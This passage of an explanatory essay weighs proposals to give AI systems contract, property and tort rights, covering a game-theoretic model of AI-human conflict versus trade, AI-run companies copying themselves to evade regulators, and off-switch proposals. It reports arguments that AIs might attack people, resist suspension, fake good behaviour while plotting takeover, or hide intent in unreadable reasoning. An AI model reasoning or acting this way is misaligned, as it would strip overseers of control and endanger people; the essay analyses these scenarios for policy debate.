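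It is also fragile. Suppose a successful attack is worth 3,999. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and humans will prefer exploiting it only if they keep more than 3,000. Together they need more than 4,000, but there is only 3,999 to share, so no version of the right can keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein add that an AI would have little reason to believe the promise. People would provide whatever this right gives the AI, so they would always be tempted to withdraw it. The temptation would be strongest if they expected the AI to become more powerful later, because they might want to strike while they could still win.

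### What enforceable contracts change

Trade can leave both sides better off. An AI needs computing power for whatever it wants to do, and people own the computers. They might give it computing time in return for a new vaccine. Without a court to enforce the deal, though, whoever performs second can take what the other side has supplied and give nothing back. The model gives these payoffs for a single trade:

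| What happens | No enforcement | A court enforces the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides perform | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one side performs | 5 for the side that cheats, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Neither side performs | 1 each | 1 each |

Without a court, if both sides perform, each gets 3. If only one performs, it gets nothing and the cheat gets 5. So both cheat, and each gets 1. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, a side that cheats when the other performs gets only 2. Each side then does better by performing, whatever the other does.

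A contract in which the AI and the humans promised not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because if one side broke it and won, no court would remain to hear the claim. An ordinary court could enforce a small contract, such as a sale of computing time.

A single trade is worth only 3 to each side, however, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. The argument depends on repetition, because an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. The choice between fighting and trading then looks like this:

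| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Contract rights make peace possible, because both sides will trade if each expects the other to. They don't guarantee peace, because mutual attack is still an equilibrium in the table. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading.

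The more trade the two sides expect, the less trust peace requires. If the AI expects 1,667 trades, it should trade only if it puts the chance of a human attack below about 0.1%. If it expects 10,000 trades, worth 30,000, it should trade unless it thinks an attack is more than 96% likely. The model is therefore much more convincing for an AI that expects to trade often and for a long time.

Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting*, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only up to a point. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, which is less than attacking is worth. Trading more often solves this problem. With a discount of 5% a year, an endless series of 84 trades a year is worth slightly more than 5,000 in total.

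The model also fixes the value of a successful attack at 5,000 whenever it happens, even though trade makes both sides richer over time. After 10,000 trades, they would together have created 60,000 in value, and an attacker could presumably seize some of it. Peace can last only if future trade is worth more than everything an attacker could take.

Some evidence from human affairs supports the idea that trade promotes peace. One review of research on trade and conflict found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as linking it to conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But all these studies are about people, and neither side could copy itself or expect to outgrow the other within a few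 years.

### Goals, courts and human work

Trade must be able to serve the AI's goals. An AI that wants to prove theorems can buy computing power to do it, but trading with people would not help an AI that wants to get rid of them. The model also treats all AIs as one player and all humans as another. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for AIs if the first capable system makes many copies that share its goals and coordinate. It is less realistic for humans, because one reckless company could attack an AI that everyone else wanted to trade with.

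Courts must also be fair to the AI, and the AI must expect them to stay fair. Human judges would decide its disputes with human customers, under laws that human voters could change. If judges routinely excused people who cheated an AI, people would again have an incentive to cheat.

The proposal therefore includes property and tort rights as well as contract rights. Without property rights, anyone could take what the AI had earned. Tort rights would let the AI sue for harm; otherwise, people could threaten to destroy it unless it agreed to their terms. Salib and Goldstein compare this to Portugal's Inquisition, which targeted wealthy Jewish merchants because it could threaten them and seize their assets. The AI would also need due process in court, but probably not the right to vote.

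Finally, people must have something to sell. At first they own resources that an AI would want, but these would eventually run out. After that, peace depends on human work, which might keep its value even if AIs were better at every task. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could check 20 translated leases in an hour. A human translator takes five hours to check them and charges $200 for the job. The AI earns more by hiring her and spending that hour designing drugs.

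The example assumes that computing power is scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for $10 an hour, it would give the leases to the copy. Even when hiring people is profitable, their wages might be too low to live on, so peaceful trade would not rule out the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Many AI owners would lose money under this proposal. The founder of the translation business now keeps the $25 profit on each order. If the agent owned its earnings, she would have to bargain with it for a share. When Salib and Goldstein write that contract rights do not take value from people, they are comparing those rights with a war against the AI. The founder would be worse off than she is now, with an obedient program that she can switch off. She would have reason to accept the change only if the agent had become powerful enough to threaten her.

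### The Rights Monster

Hoel and Aguirre consider two ways an AI might become a legal person. The first is natural personhood, which humans have. They argue that this requires a single consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. In their view, current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and any consciousness they do have isn't the right kind, partly because advanced systems increasingly work as swarms. The second is juristic personhood, the more practical status that companies have.

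Only their objections to the second way matter for business. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, describes rights as freedom from control together with powers to act in the world, so giving AI rights means giving up some control over it. He expects AIs to use almost any rights they get to demand more, and thinks people will sympathise with them much more easily than with companies. If AIs ever got the vote, they could copy themselves and outnumber human voters.

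Companies provide some support for this prediction. Over several centuries they have gained many rights that people have, and in the United States they can spend money to influence elections. But they still can't vote in national elections, even though they owned property and made contracts long before AI existed, so legislatures can grant some rights without eventually granting all of them. The argument is stronger if AIs, unlike companies, can make their own case to the public.

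Hoel and Aguirre are most concerned about AI-run companies, which they call machine corporations, or M-corps. Markovic (2026) summarises their reasoning in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. An M-corp has nobody a court can imprison, so the worst it faces is a fine or dissolution. Suppose it could earn $100,000 by breaking a rule, with a one-in-five chance of a $300,000 fine. The expected fine is $60,000, so it would gain $40,000 on average by breaking the rule. A human director would also have to consider the risk of prison.

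A legislature could raise the fine to $600,000, which would make the expected fine $120,000 and remove the profit. But this would deter only a company that had $600,000 to lose.

Copying makes enforcement harder still. In one of their scenarios, thousands of M-corps are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files lawsuits, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. LoPucki described a similar scheme with three companies, and the argument gets stronger as software becomes able to handle the paperwork for thousands.

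Markovic also argues that an M-corp's intent would be hard to prove. Prosecutors usually show a company's intent through what its employees intended, but an M-corp's intent would have to be found in reasoning logs that could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. Delaware's draft would help in a civil case, because it presumes that an AI agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts.

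### What Hoel and Aguirre recommend

Their main recommendation is that every company formed or operating in a jurisdiction should have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. Markovic lists several others:

- a national register of AI agents, with an identifier like a license plate that links each agent to a human supervisor;
- a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read;
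- more liability for developers whose opaque agents cause harm;
- international money-laundering standards that would cut M-corps off from banks.

They also want developers to build "qualiaphobic" AI, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Hoel regards this as a matter of moral consistency, because a society that denies AI systems personhood should avoid building ones that might deserve it.

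The recommendation on human control would cover ordinary LLCs, unlike Wyoming's rule for DAOs. But any rule on human control faces two familiar problems, which Markovic says Hoel and Aguirre leave open: how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed elsewhere, and how to stop people from taking money to act as the responsible human.

A California law in force since January 2026 deals with a smaller part of the problem. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself. This would help the tenant with the mistranslated lease only if she could find a developer or user who could pay damages.

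### Could an AI have rights and an off-switch?

Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of AI rights is about shutting systems down. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) answer four well-known critics, Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark, who fear that rights for AI would make a mandatory off-switch harder to justify.

Alexander and Simon reply that US law already balances one person's rights against other people's safety. They argue that a court could uphold an off-switch even for an AI with the full rights of a natural person, as long as somebody regularly reviewed whether the AI was still safe to run. The switch would suspend the AI and store its state so that it could be restarted later. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. They take no position on whether anyone should build such systems and describe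 their work as a plan B in case a ban fails.

Their distinction is useful and answers part of the objection about control. But an off-switch would do little about an AI that had already set up a thousand companies, each with its own copy of the software. The switch also creates a difficulty for the trading model, in which shutdown counts as an attack. An AI might resist the switch because it couldn't pursue its goals while suspended. It would have less reason to resist if it expected an honest review and a restart, since it could then go back to trading.

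Other supporters of AI rights would reject the off switch. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AIs will fake good behaviour and plot a takeover as long as people deny them rights, and that they need protection from any outside interference they haven't agreed to. That protection would seem to cover suspension. It would also extend to an AI that people had good reason to believe was dangerous, which neither Salib and Goldstein's argument nor the off-switch proposal requires.

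In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Pasquale (2024) worries more about the companies behind the machines. The paper argues that the closest parallel to robot rights is corporate rights, which have mostly helped owners of capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. Robot rights could similarly shield AI firms from responsibility. The danger would be greatest if a developer could create an AI, profit from its work under a contract and then tell an injured customer to sue the AI.

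### Direct rights or a company?

Under direct rights, the AI itself would own the money and owe the debts. Under a wrapper, a company does both. This difference matters a great deal if a person controls the company and much less if nobody does:

| | Direct rights | Company that a person controls | Company that no person controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the earnings? | The AI | The company | The company |
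| Who decides how to use them? | The AI | The person | The software |
| Who decides whether to sue? | The AI | The person | The software |
| Can someone delete the AI at will? | No | Yes, if the company owns it | Not lawfully, if the company owns it |
| Who owes the debts after the AI copies itself? | Unclear | The company | The company |

Hoel and Aguirre write that Delaware's AIC would give an AI agent "corporation-type rights in practice". Hoel also writes that the AI would inherit all the rights of the company it ran. Both claims are too strong for the draft as written, because the AIC's member can replace the agent, take the surplus and decide whether to sue. The agent therefore has no rights it can use against the member. The claims are much closer to true of a zero-member LLC, or of two LLCs that own each other.

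For the same reason, an AIC would not produce the peace that Salib and Goldstein hope for. In their model, the AI cooperates because it can keep what it earns. If the founder can take the company's savings and install a different agent, the AI has little to gain from years of honest trading. A zero-member LLC would come closer to what they want. It could own both the money and the software, so anyone who destroyed the software would be damaging the company's property.

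One clear advantage of companies, and the reason for the A-corp proposal, is that their debts stay in one place however often the software copies itself. If the translation agent owed money in its own name and then copied itself, a court would have to decide whether one copy or all of them owed it, and whether they shared a bank account. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell AIs apart.

Direct rights might also make it cheaper to avoid debts. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Zucca treats granting an AI personhood as granting it limited liability, with the usual danger that one business will split into many with few assets. Forty AICs would at least have to pay Delaware $40,000 a year, but forty AI copies with rights of their own might pay nothing unless the law required them to register and hold capital.

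### What would make each side right?

The case for granting AI systems these rights depends largely on whether people can still switch them off. While they can, people have little reason to grant rights under Salib and Goldstein's model, because a system that cannot resist is not a strategic opponent. A rule that keeps a human in charge would be less burdensome and safer. If AIs became able to resist but were not certain to win, the case for letting them trade would be much stronger, since an owner's legal right to delete such a system might provoke the conflict that people wanted to avoid.

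The two sides also disagree about whether an AI with property is easier to punish. Salib and Goldstein argue that it would have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence. Hoel and Aguirre's scenario of companies that pass assets among themselves suggests that an AI could often avoid losing its property. Ordinary AI-run companies could provide evidence. If courts regularly collected judgments from them, the deterrence argument would look stronger, but if the companies mostly emptied their accounts and reappeared under new names, there would be good reason not to give the same software rights of its own.

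A reversible trial cannot settle everything, because the trading model depends on lasting rights. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation emerges only if the number of trades has no fixed limit. Delaware's draft Act would expire in 36 months, and an AI that knew its rights would end then might behave well at first but have no reason to near the end. To get the benefits Salib and Goldstein describe, people would have to make a commitment that the AI believed was permanent. If Hoel and Aguirre are right about where such rights lead, that commitment would also be very hard to undo.
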